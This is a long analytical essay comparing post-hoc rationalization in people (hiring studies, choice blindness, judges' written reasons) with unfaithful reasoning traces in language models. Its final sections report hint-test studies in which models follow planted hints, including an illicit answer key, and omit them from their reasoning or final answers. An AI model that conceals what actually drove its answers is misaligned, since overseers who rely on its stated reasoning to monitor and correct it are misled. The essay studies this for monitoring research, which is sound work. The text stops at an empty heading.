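# Post-hoc rationalization in human institutions and in AI reasoning traces

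## What post-hoc rationalization is, and three kinds of record

Post-hoc rationalization means giving reasons that justify a decision but did not produce it. For example, a manager promotes a friend and cites the friend's sales figures, or a ministry picks a site for a prison and then commissions a study that recommends it. Psychologists and philosophers developed the idea to describe individuals, and courts and auditors encounter it in organizations. AI researchers now study something similar in language models, which write reasons for an answer as fluently as they write the answer. In all these settings, someone who wasn't there when the decision was made has to rely on the written reasons.

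*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) defines rationalization as the reverse of rational action. A person acting rationally starts from beliefs and desires and works out what to do, whereas a person rationalizing acts first and then constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. In Cushman's example, a rational man shoots another man because he wants to live and believes the other is about to kill him. A rationalizer shoots, then concludes from having shot that the other man was a threat. Cushman argues that rationalization is beneficial on average, because instincts and habits carry useful information and people can learn from them by inventing reasons for the actions they prompted. By his definition, the invented reasons still did not cause the act, though they may be good ones to hold in future.

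"Post hoc" means after the person has decided, which can be well before the decision is announced. If an official makes up her mind on Monday, writes the reasons in a memo on Tuesday and signs on Friday, the memo is post hoc even though it predates the formal decision.

In *A theory of rationalization*, Schwitzgebel (2015) defines a person as rationalizing a belief when she holds it, tries to justify it so that it looks rational, comes to accept the justification as her grounds, and holds the belief from causes "very different" from those grounds. The word "very" matters because most decisions have several causes, and a stated reason can be true but leave some of them out. For example, a recruiter might turn someone down partly for thin experience and partly for an accent, but mention only the experience.

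### Lying and confabulation

Schwitzgebel's definition of post-hoc rationalization requires the person to accept her own justification. The broader definition covers any reasons that justify a decision but did not produce it. It does not specify whether the speaker knows that they did not produce it, which is what distinguishes lying from confabulation.

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most commonly accepted definition is that to lie is to assert something one believes to be false, intending to deceive the hearer about it. A person who lies about her reasons knows the real cause, or thinks she does, and hides it.

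A person who confabulates does not know the real cause of something but sincerely offers an explanation anyway. The term was first used for clinical cases. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, who has been married for thirty years and has four children. His memory is damaged, and he believes he has been married for four months. When asked how he can already have four children, he says they are adopted. Bortolotti finds the same pattern in healthy people who explain their choices. On this account, people confabulate only when they do not know some key cause of their choice and make a claim about its causes without proper grounds. The explanation need not be false, since it can turn out true by luck.

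Her workplace case is a company director who hires Tim over Arya and explains that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience. In fact the two performed equally well and had equal experience, and an implicit bias drove the choice. The director might miss the bias because she has never heard of such biases, because she attended a training day on them but refuses to believe she has one, or because she knows about them but thinks it too far-fetched that they affect her. In the second case she is close to lying, but a memo giving her reasons would read the same in all three.

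Lying and confabulation can therefore both produce a post-hoc rationalization, and they differ in the speaker's state of mind. That is hard to establish even for one director. On a committee, one member may know the real cause while another does not, and it is unclear whether the concept of sincerity applies to a language model at all. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) calls model outputs only a possible "structural analog" of confabulation. Applying the broader definition requires knowing only what produced the decision and what reasons the decider gave.

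### Why a good justification can be a false explanation

Philosophers of action distinguish reasons that favour an act, reasons that motivate the person and reasons that explain what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the distinction with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which gives a finance minister a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt minister introduces it because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. If she cites obesity in parliament, everything she says about the tax may be true, and the tax may be the right policy, but her speech gives a false account of why she introduced it.

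In a harder, more everyday example from the same entry, someone vacuums early in the morning, knowing that he will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. He is aware of both reasons but may act on only one. So showing that a reason was good, or even that the person had it in mind beforehand, does not show that he acted on it.

The question "why?" adds to the difficulty because, as Bortolotti points out, people can hear it as a request for either an explanation or a justification. A director asked "Why Tim?" may make the case for Tim without meaning to describe how she chose him. She hasn't been dishonest, but a reader who takes her answer as an account of how she decided will be misled.

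Stated reasons are *faithful* if they report what produced the decision, and *plausible* if a reader finds them convincing. "His file was on top of the pile" may be a faithful reason for hiring someone, but it is hardly plausible as a ground for hiring. Wang (2026) argues that the two require different evidence in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, which discusses the use of language models to explain human choices. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but testing faithfulness takes evidence about the process itself, such as whether the choice changes when someone removes the supposed cause. Wang imagines a system that predicts people's choices from surface correlations, paired with a narrator that adds a persuasive psychological explanation to each prediction. It would score well on accuracy and plausibility without having identified why people made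 their choices.

### Language models, reasoning traces and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. Developers set its billions of internal numbers by training it on vast amounts of writing and then rewarding good answers. Those numbers contain no readable rule that explains why the model gave a particular answer, which is a large part of why its own written reasons attract so much interest.

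A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Developers now train models specifically to write one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text can affect the outcome. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each piece of text. Information from the late layers can return to the early ones only through text already written. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. On hard tasks, the model needs to write a trace. On easier ones, it may only tend to write one, and might have given the same answer without it. Even on a hard task, some of the relevant reasoning can happen inside the network and never appear in the text.

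An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. Each action, such as running a command or opening a page, is a tool call. *Thinking*, a technical guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a simple example. A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model reasons and calls a weather tool, the tool returns "20°C, sunny", and the model writes its reply. In practice, an agent may make hundreds of calls, with new reasoning between them. The transcript is the stored sequence of inputs, reasoning trace, tool calls and results.

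People outside the developer seldom see the trace itself. Anthropic never returns the raw text to customers. They can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models return no readable reasoning by default. The full reasoning is sent encrypted, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* notes that someone inspecting a transcript cannot read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise states that the reasoning is not visible through its API.

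### What a model has to go on when someone asks it why

A person asked about last month's decision has a memory of it, however poor, while a model has the text in its context and general knowledge from training. That knowledge includes a lot about the reasons people usually give for such decisions.

How much text remains depends on the product and its settings. In the multi-step conversations that OpenAI's guide describes, inputs and outputs carry over from one step to the next, but the reasoning does not. Anthropic's recent models keep their earlier reasoning by default. Some older ones keep it only for the current turn, and if a user switches to a model that cannot read the earlier reasoning, the new model answers without it. The evidence the agent worked from can also be removed. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text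 once a conversation grows too long.

Chacón Sartori concludes that a model asked for an explanation returns statistically probable text, with no access to the causes it describes. That may be too strong, because a model that rereads an unaltered conversation repeats much of the internal computation that led to its decision. The causes are in some sense still present, and experiments are needed to find out whether the model can report them. If the reasoning or the tool results are no longer in the conversation, however, the model is explaining its decision from an incomplete record.

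### Three kinds of record

A *later account* is the reasons a decision-maker gives after the decision. A *contemporaneous account* is the reasons a decision-maker writes down while deciding. An *event log* is a record of actions kept by a system or person other than the one acting. These records differ in three separate ways, although people often rank them on a single scale from weak to strong evidence.

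| | Later account | Contemporaneous account | Event log |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the record arise? | After the decision | During the deciding | As each action happens |
| Who makes it? | The decision-maker | The decision-maker | Someone or something else |
| Is making it part of deciding? | No | Sometimes | Normally not |

The "sometimes" causes most of the difficulty, because a date stamp settles only the question of when.

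In another version of the Tim and Arya case, a committee of three replaces the director, and the hidden cause is different. Tim and Arya are still equally experienced. The committee chooses Tim because of the line "Referred by the head of sales" at the top of his file. Without that line, Arya would get the job.

A month later Arya asks for feedback, and the chair writes that Tim had more relevant experience. This is the later account. To write it, the chair can draw on her memory of the meeting, the two files, and a good sense of which reasons an employer can respectably give. She is confabulating if she didn't notice that the referral influenced the decision, and lying if she remembers a colleague remarking that the head of sales would be pleased and knows that this settled it.

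The contemporaneous account is the set of score sheets that the members filled in at the meeting. Under "experience" they gave Tim a four and Arya a three. If the committee had bound itself to hire whoever got the higher total, filling in the sheets was part of deciding, and a different number could have changed who was hired. If the members instead agreed on Tim within five minutes and completed the forms to match, the same sheets are a rationalization, despite being written at the meeting. Even under the binding rule, the referral may have raised Tim's score from a three to a four. The sheets would then correctly show that the scores decided the hire, but not that the referral had influenced the scores.

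The event log from the company's recruitment software shows that, before the vote, all three members opened Tim's full work history and only the chair opened Arya's. The log doesn't record reasons, but it casts some doubt on the chair's letter, because two members compared the candidates' experience after opening only Tim's history. It doesn't show that the referral was the reason for the choice, since members in a hurry would have left the same entries.

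Now suppose the company has an agent screen the same applicants and draw up a shortlist. The referral line has the same effect, and the agent picks Tim but not Arya.

A recruiter asks the agent why it favored Tim over Arya, and it answers that Tim had more relevant experience. By then, the software may have replaced both files in the conversation with placeholders. The model would be describing Arya's career without access to her file, but its answer could sound as confident as if the file were still there.

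The agent's contemporaneous account is its reasoning trace, written after it opened the files and before it produced the list. In the trace, the agent wrote that Tim has a strong background and that Arya's is unclear. Ranking a large pool may well require written working, so parts of the trace probably did contribute to the ranking. But the model may have settled this comparison when it read the referral line, before it wrote the sentence about backgrounds. The company can also read only a summary of the trace, which has a different author. Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, noting what they have just found and will do next. Anthropic's guide describes these updates as written for the person watching rather than as reasoning, so they date from the time of the decision but aren't meant to be part of it.

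The platform that runs the agent's tools records each call and its result in the event log. Here the log shows that the agent opened Tim's work history and never opened Arya's. The recording has to happen outside the agent, because a file the agent keeps of its own actions is an account, even if it is named "log". The platform's copy of the tool results also contains the referral line, which proves that the line was in the model's input when it ranked the two, but not that the line affected the ranking.

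## Experiments on people whose stated reasons omit a known influence

Whether the referral line got Tim the job depends on what the committee would have done without it. The company can't rerun the meeting, but an experimenter can approximate that by preparing two versions of Tim's file, identical except that only one has the line, and giving each of many committees one version at random. The two groups of committees will be alike on average, so if they hire Tim at different rates, the cause is either the line or chance, and she can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. She then reads the committees' stated reasons to see whether they mention the line.

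A *planted influence* is a factor that an experimenter adds at random. Suppose 70 of 100 committees hire Tim when the line is in his file, and 40 of 100 hire him when it isn't. The line then changed the decisions of at least about 30 of the committees that saw it. The *acknowledgment rate* is the share of changed decisions whose stated reasons mention the influence. If three of the committees that saw the line mention it in their reasons, the rate is at most about 3 in 30, or 10 percent.

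The experimenter still can't tell which 30 committees the line swayed, because about 40 of the 70 that hired Tim would have hired him anyway, and their paperwork may look the same as the other 30's. Researchers who use this design on language models can give the same model both versions of the file, which is harder to do with people because they remember the first version after deciding on it.

### Stockings and switched photographs

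Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, they cited qualities such as the knit or the workmanship. None mentioned position, and when the interviewers suggested that it might have mattered, nearly all denied it.

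Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. When asked for a cause, people pick one that seems plausible, using the same general theories about behavior that anyone else would use. Nisbett and Bellows tested this in 1977 with a fictional job application. They randomly varied several facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview, and asked students how much each fact had affected their judgments of her. For most judgments, though not those of her intelligence, the students' answers matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the facts described much better than they matched the measured effects. If that holds generally, people's later explanations of their decisions may contain little that a well-informed outsider couldn't have guessed.

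Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The same critics reanalyzed the job-application data with different statistics and found clear evidence that the students had some access to what influenced them. They thought it more useful to ask when people have such access than whether they have it.

Another difficulty with the stocking study is that each shopper saw only one arrangement. The position effect appears in the tally of 52 choices, which no shopper had. A philosophical critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that people who cite the study against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to observe. A shopper might accurately report that she was admiring the weave when she chose, without knowing that she would have admired any pair in that position. Her report would still leave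 out something important about what produced the choice.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Including those who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to about a quarter. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally picked wore none.

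The researchers called this choice blindness. A follow-up paper, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), compared the wording of the explanations for swapped and genuine choices and found very few differences, so a reader of the transcripts would have struggled to pick out the explanations for choices the participants had not made. The Lund group later got similar results with jam and tea in a supermarket, and in 2012 with a questionnaire about moral principles. In the questionnaire study, 69 percent of 160 participants accepted at least one of two answers that the experimenters had secretly reversed.

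Choice blindness experiments are limited evidence about how people ordinarily explain their choices. The experimenters changed the outcome of the choice rather than its cause, so the results show how easily people can invent reasons, but not how often they do so without being tricked. Some participants may also have noticed the change and kept quiet out of politeness.

### Investing and hiring

Institutions have to decide whether to keep funding projects that are going badly. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive at a fictional company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others learned that someone else had already chosen. Staw then told each student, at random, that the chosen division had done well or badly, and asked them to split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose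 own choice had failed gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $9 million.

Students whose own pick had succeeded gave it only about $9 million, so belief in the division they had picked can't fully explain the larger sums from students whose pick had failed. Staw proposed that people put in more money to justify what they had already put in. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, which pooled later experiments of this kind, also found that people commit more to a failing course when they were responsible for starting it. Staw's experiment demonstrates a motive for rationalizing, but he measured money rather than written reasons, so it doesn't show what the students would have put in the investment memo.

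In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) asked male undergraduates to choose a manager for a construction company and give their reasons. Of the two strongest applicants, one had more education and the other had more experience. About three-quarters of the students chose the better-educated applicant, both when the files didn't indicate gender and when that applicant was a man and the other a woman. When the woman had more education, fewer than half chose her. The students' stated criteria shifted to match. About half called education the most important qualification when the man had more of it, compared with about one in five when the woman did.

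A real company would accept any one of these explanations. It's reasonable to think a building firm needs experience more than degrees, and some of the men who chose the experienced man would no doubt have done so whatever the candidates' genders. Only someone who compares the groups can see the problem.

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found the same flexibility with a single applicant for police chief. The applicant, called Michael in some files and Michelle in others, was either streetwise or well educated. Students rated education as more important when Michael had it than when he lacked it, but they didn't adjust the criteria in Michelle's favor. Those who thought of themselves as more objective showed more bias, which is some evidence that they weren't knowingly hiding a bias. In a further experiment, students committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's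 gender, and the preference for the man disappeared.

These were modest samples of American students, who had no professional training and were not accountable to anyone. Holste and Spamann (2025) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges, can plausibly show how courts decide. Judges are also the obvious people to study here because giving reasons is part of their job.

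### American judges and a general's appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior general had sent weapons and staff to an allied army, knowing that it was committing atrocities. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting the army's crimes. The appeal depended on whether the law requires such help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes, or whether any substantial help is enough.

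Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied two things. One was the precedent, an earlier decision by the same tribunal's appeals chamber. Half the judges got a decision that favored the general because it defined the offense as requiring specific direction, though only in a passing remark. The other half got a decision that went against him because it held that the law had no such requirement, though that case concerned an officer in the same organization as the killers. Both precedents were weak enough that a competent lawyer could argue against applying them.

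The other thing they varied was the general himself. He was either an unsympathetic Serb named Vuković or a sympathetic Croat named Horvat, and the two differed in nationality, biography and attitude, none of which had any bearing on the legal question. (Because these traits came as a bundle, the experiment can't say which of them mattered.)

Judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other defendant's, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have the bigger effect. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's character.

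By the method described above, at least 45 percent of the judges, or about 14 of the 32, would have decided differently had they drawn the other defendant. None of them mentioned this influence, so the measured acknowledgment rate is zero. But finding no mentions in only 14 decisions doesn't rule out a true rate as high as one in five. The 45-point gap is also uncertain, with a margin of error of 25 to 30 points either way if half the judges drew each defendant. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred, so the effect was probably real, but it could have been much smaller than 45 points.

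Later work gives more reason for caution. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, after publicly registering their analysis plan. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the outcome, and at best weak evidence that the law did. This may differ from the 2016 result because a war criminal arouses stronger feelings than a careless driver, or because the 2016 result was due to chance. Spamann and Klöhn themselves called for replication. However, earlier experiments with real judges, reported by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) in *Heart Versus Head*, suggest that judges have trouble setting aside their feelings about the people in front of them.

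The result doesn't carry over to law students. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 of the federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who decided the same case. The students followed the precedent and showed no comparable effect of sympathy. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did the same when Posner and Saran (2025) gave it the case in *Judge AI*. These differences make it harder to draw conclusions about hiring managers from experiments on undergraduates.

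### Chinese judges and a precedent they may not cite

China's Supreme People's Court, by contrast, forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of officially edited "guiding cases". In surveys, most Chinese judges say that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the general's appeal to 48 judges in Zhejiang province and added a third, much stronger precedent. This was the tribunal's actual ruling in the real general's favor, with the names and setting changed so that it looked like a different case.

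Six of the ten judges who received the strong precedent overturned the conviction, compared with 14 percent and 18 percent of those who received the two weak precedents. The judges worked on a laptop or tablet, and the researchers' server logged, in ten-second steps, which passages each judge had open. On average they spent about three minutes on the precedent and less than one minute on the statute, and about two-thirds opened the precedent first.

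Only 14 of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons, and six of those refused to follow it. Of the ten judges who had the strong precedent, two mentioned it, and one of them followed it. Going by the other groups, one or two of the ten would have overturned the conviction anyway, so the precedent probably changed about four decisions, and at most one of those judges mentioned it.

That estimate rests on very few people. Liu and colleagues report that their main result holds when they leave out the 14 judges who mentioned the precedent, but weakens when they leave out seven judges whose reasons ignored the applicable law or the agreed facts. Chance would then produce differences that large about one time in ten, instead of one in fifty. Four more judges withdrew their data after learning what the study was about.

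The Chinese experiment was part of a larger project whose pooled results are less clear. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports on 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, who worked on the same type of appeal and then set a prison sentence. The researchers varied the precedent, the defendant and a suggested sentence length, and again logged which documents the judges used. Across the seven countries combined, precedent had a barely detectable effect, even though some judges received a precedent that strongly favored the defendant. The estimated effects of the defendant's irrelevant traits and of the suggested sentence were larger.

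In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judges, Engel (2022) summarizes the research as showing that judges claim to follow precedent without really doing so where the law binds them to it, and take it into account where the rules forbid it. I give the second claim less weight because it rests on ten judges and a pooled effect close to zero.

 

The difference in the written reasons is more reliable because it doesn't depend on estimating an effect. American judges generally discussed the precedent and often claimed to follow it. Most Chinese judges didn't mention it, although according to the log they typically read it. In both countries, judges included what a judgment there is expected to include.

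### How legal reasons can cover a bias

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments on serving Chinese judges. They again found that factors outside the law could influence decisions, and they examined the arguments the judges made for their decisions. Some judges interpreted a legal standard or concept to suit the result, or finessed the question of whether a law applied. Others inferred or denied that the defendant had caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or drew different conclusions from the same facts.

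An unbiased judge also has to do all of these things. In the reasons that Liu, Klöhn and Spamann collected in the general's case, one judge who had the unsympathetic defendant accepted that help must be specifically directed at a crime, but took this to mean giving material help while knowing about the crime. On that reading the general was guilty. Another judge stretched the phrase in much the same way to convict the sympathetic defendant, so the first judge's reading is not clear evidence of bias. A reader with only one of these opinions cannot tell whether sympathy played a part. Liu and Li conclude that detailed reasoning is a doubtful guarantee of transparency.

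*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on real courts. Law faculty and students wrote Wikipedia articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions, and the researchers published 77 of the articles, chosen at random. Ireland's High Court then cited the cases with published articles more often than the others, and its judgments used wording similar to the articles'. The researchers found no significant effect in the two higher courts, which have lighter caseloads. According to MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*, the effect was especially strong when the cited case supported the judge's own argument.

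In The Irish Times' *Research suggesting Wikipedia may influence legal reasoning of Irish judges 'clearly wrong'* (2022), judicial sources rejected the finding, insisting that judgments rest on legal authorities and the submissions before the court. They could be right about what the judges did, since lawyers or clerks may have read the Wikipedia articles and passed on the cases. Wikipedia could then influence a judge who had never opened it. The trial measured which cases judges cited, not who won, so it shows that an unacknowledged source shaped the written reasons but not whether it changed any outcome.

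### Concealment or ignorance

A judge who omits an influence may be hiding it or may not know about it, and the planted-influence design can't distinguish these cases. Asking directly doesn't help much, because someone who is lying and someone who is unaware will both deny the influence.

The Chinese judges had spent minutes reading the precedent, so they knew about it, and Liu and colleagues say the judges concealed its influence. But the judges were anonymous and could have cited it without consequences. Some may have left it out from habit, since Chinese judgments don't mention such cases, or because they thought the statute would have led them to the same decision.

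When the influence is sympathy, it seems more likely that judges are unaware of it. Engel describes research in which people faced with ambiguous evidence form a provisional conclusion, reinterpret the evidence in light of it, and repeat this until the evidence and the conclusion fit together. They can become partisan while believing they are impartial. If a judge's dislike of Vuković influences her early in this process, the legal arguments against him will seem strong to her by the time she writes her reasons, and she may sincerely think they decided the case.

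Vuković also could not use the experiment to challenge his own conviction, because up to 55 percent of the judges might have decided the same way for either man, and his judge could be one of them. The 45-point gap would instead justify changing the procedure for all such cases, such as by keeping irrelevant biography out of the file.

### Whether rationalization is useful

Some researchers think these experiments make rationalization look worse than it is. Cushman argues that people learn from their instincts by inventing reasons for what those instincts prompted them to do. If he is right, the invented reasons should affect later choices, and they seem to. In 2014 the Lund group repeated the face experiment and then had participants choose again between the same pairs. People who had received the wrong photograph and accepted it became more likely to choose that face the second time.

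People do learn from their rationalizations, but here a card trick prompted those rationalizations. This is consistent with Cushman's view, since he claims only that rationalization is beneficial on average, and experimenters deliberately pick influences that carry no useful information. A recruiter's unexplained doubts about a candidate may well be more informative than the position of a pair of stockings. But the benefit depends on the hidden influence being a good one. If a committee prefers Tim because of a referral and explains this by his experience, it may overrate experience in the next round.

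In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning is most useful in groups because it evolved mainly for persuading others and evaluating their arguments. This would explain why people defend their own conclusions one-sidedly and leave listeners to find the flaws. Mercier and Sperber cite a logic puzzle that Moshman and Geil gave to students in 1998, which 9 percent of those working alone solved, compared with 75 percent of groups.

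A later experiment by Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) supports the idea that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, and later saw one of their own arguments presented as someone else's. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their original answer was wrong.

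This is a good defense of giving reasons. An appeal court can find the flaw in a bad legal argument whether or not the argument produced the decision. Expecting to have to argue may also improve the decision if the reasons come first, as in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), an experiment on judges who wrote their reasons before deciding. But listeners can only criticize the arguments they hear. Readers of the American judges' opinions could not object to the role of the general's character, because no opinion mentioned it. A colleague of one of Norton's students could not have faulted him for preferring experience to education unless she had also seen what he said when the man had the degree.

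## Experiments on models whose reasoning traces omit a known influence

A researcher can show a language model Tim's file with and without the referral line in separate conversations, so that the model has no memory of the first run. Most experiments of this kind use exam questions instead of job applications, because exam questions are plentiful and have known answers. The planted influence is a hint that points to one of the answers.

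### The hint test

The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. She then asks the same question in a new conversation, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. She keeps the case only if the model switches to D, and then checks whether the reasoning trace mentions the professor. After many questions, the share of kept cases whose traces mention the professor gives a first estimate of the acknowledgment rate.

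That estimate includes some switches that the hint didn't cause, because models pick their words partly at random and may answer an identical question differently on a second run. One correction assumes that a model changing its answer by chance is equally likely to land on any of the other options. Switches to options that nobody hinted at then indicate how many of the switches to D would have happened anyway:

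acknowledgment rate = M ÷ (H − O ÷ (n − 2))

H is the number of answers that switched to the hinted option, and M is the number of those whose traces mention the hint. O is the number of answers that switched to any other option, and n is the number of options per question. Subtracting 2 from n excludes the original answer and the hinted one.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with one. With the hint, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 80 switch to one of the two remaining options. If chance switches are spread evenly across the options, they account for about 40 of the 200, so the hint changed about 160 answers. If 64 of the 200 traces mention the hint, the rate of mention is 32 percent before correcting for chance and 40 percent after.

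METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that chance switches spread evenly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without any hint. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If its switches were spread evenly over the three other options, it would have had to change about 48 of its 52 wrong answers to get 16 right, which seems unlikely. A model that changes its answer probably tends to move toward the correct one. When the hint points to the correct answer, the correction therefore removes too few chance switches. The traces for the remaining chance switches omit the hint because it played no part, but the test counts them as failures to acknowledge it.

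### Results from 2026

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, several of them then only months old. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' internal numbers, so outsiders can run them and read their full traces. Young asked each model 498 questions, then repeated every question with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. The first five hints presented that answer, respectively, as a professor's opinion, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, part of the question's data file, what the grading software expected, and information from unauthorized access to the answer key. The sixth had no wording and only moved the hinted answer to the top of the list.

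The main results cover only the five written hints, which changed 10,276 answers, because reordering the options changed few. Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model used as a judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates, and two models of the same size scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent. Young did not correct for answers that changed by chance, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

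The models acknowledged some hints much more often than others. The rate was 35.5 percent when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, 53.9 percent for the professor's opinion and 79.4 percent for the stolen answer key. The models may have mentioned the answer key more often because using one is more unusual than agreeing with an expert. But Young also explicitly told the models to use the stolen answer, which may have made them more likely to mention it.

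These figures also depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. The judge counted a trace only if it relied on the hint to reach the answer. Young's other method counted any trace containing a telltale phrase, such as one about what the professor believed, and sent the rest to a panel of three models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent on the same traces, and 97.3 percent for the professor's opinion. Nearly all of the traces in that last group apparently mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half of them as relying on the professor's view. If acknowledging an influence only means mentioning it, the higher figures are more accurate.

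A person who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they know. Brevity could also explain it, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the trace. Customers of closed models usually can't read the trace, so they have to rely on the answer.

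Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested eleven models, including closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 60 questions that each model could usually answer unaided. Every model followed simple hints to a wrong answer, without mentioning them, more often than it chose that answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for two of the models and 38 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure presumably comes from a summary of its reasoning, which may have omitted some mentions of the hints. Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but GPT-5.5 was more likely to leave a hint out of its reasoning when it did follow one.

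### Earlier versions of the test

The design dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues published "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think". According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position. The experiment resembles the stocking study, except that the researchers could also ask each model the same question without the pattern.

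In this result, similar traces went with different answers. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 blog post by nostalgebraist, explains that the question must therefore have affected the answer by some route other than the written reasoning.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote out their reasoning only when prompted. Models trained to reason at length tend to mention hints more often. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7 percent on the professor hint, compared with 43.9 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary model from the same developer. The paper also examined cases that the hint test discards, in which the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading hint. These made up 67 to 76 percent of cases, and many of their traces didn't mention the hint either. Such omissions are weak evidence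 of a false account, because a hint that didn't change the answer may not have been worth mentioning.

The best-known results come from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", which introduced the six types of hint that Young later reworded. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared to rely on a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, according to the news report *Reasoning for No Reason*. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39 percent. Chen and colleagues also found that traces omitting the hint were longer on average than traces mentioning it. Young found no consistent relationship across models between a trace's length and whether it mentioned the hint.

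Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found that it admitted its influences 74.8 percent of the time, nearly double Chen's 39 percent. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have applied a looser standard, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Nobody has established how much each contributed. Chen's figure therefore reflects the choice of hints and judge as much as the model.

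Young tested only wrong hints, and models may mention helpful hints far less often. Young cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. Chance may explain part of this gap, since a model can reach the right answer on a second try without using the hint.

### What a missing hint shows

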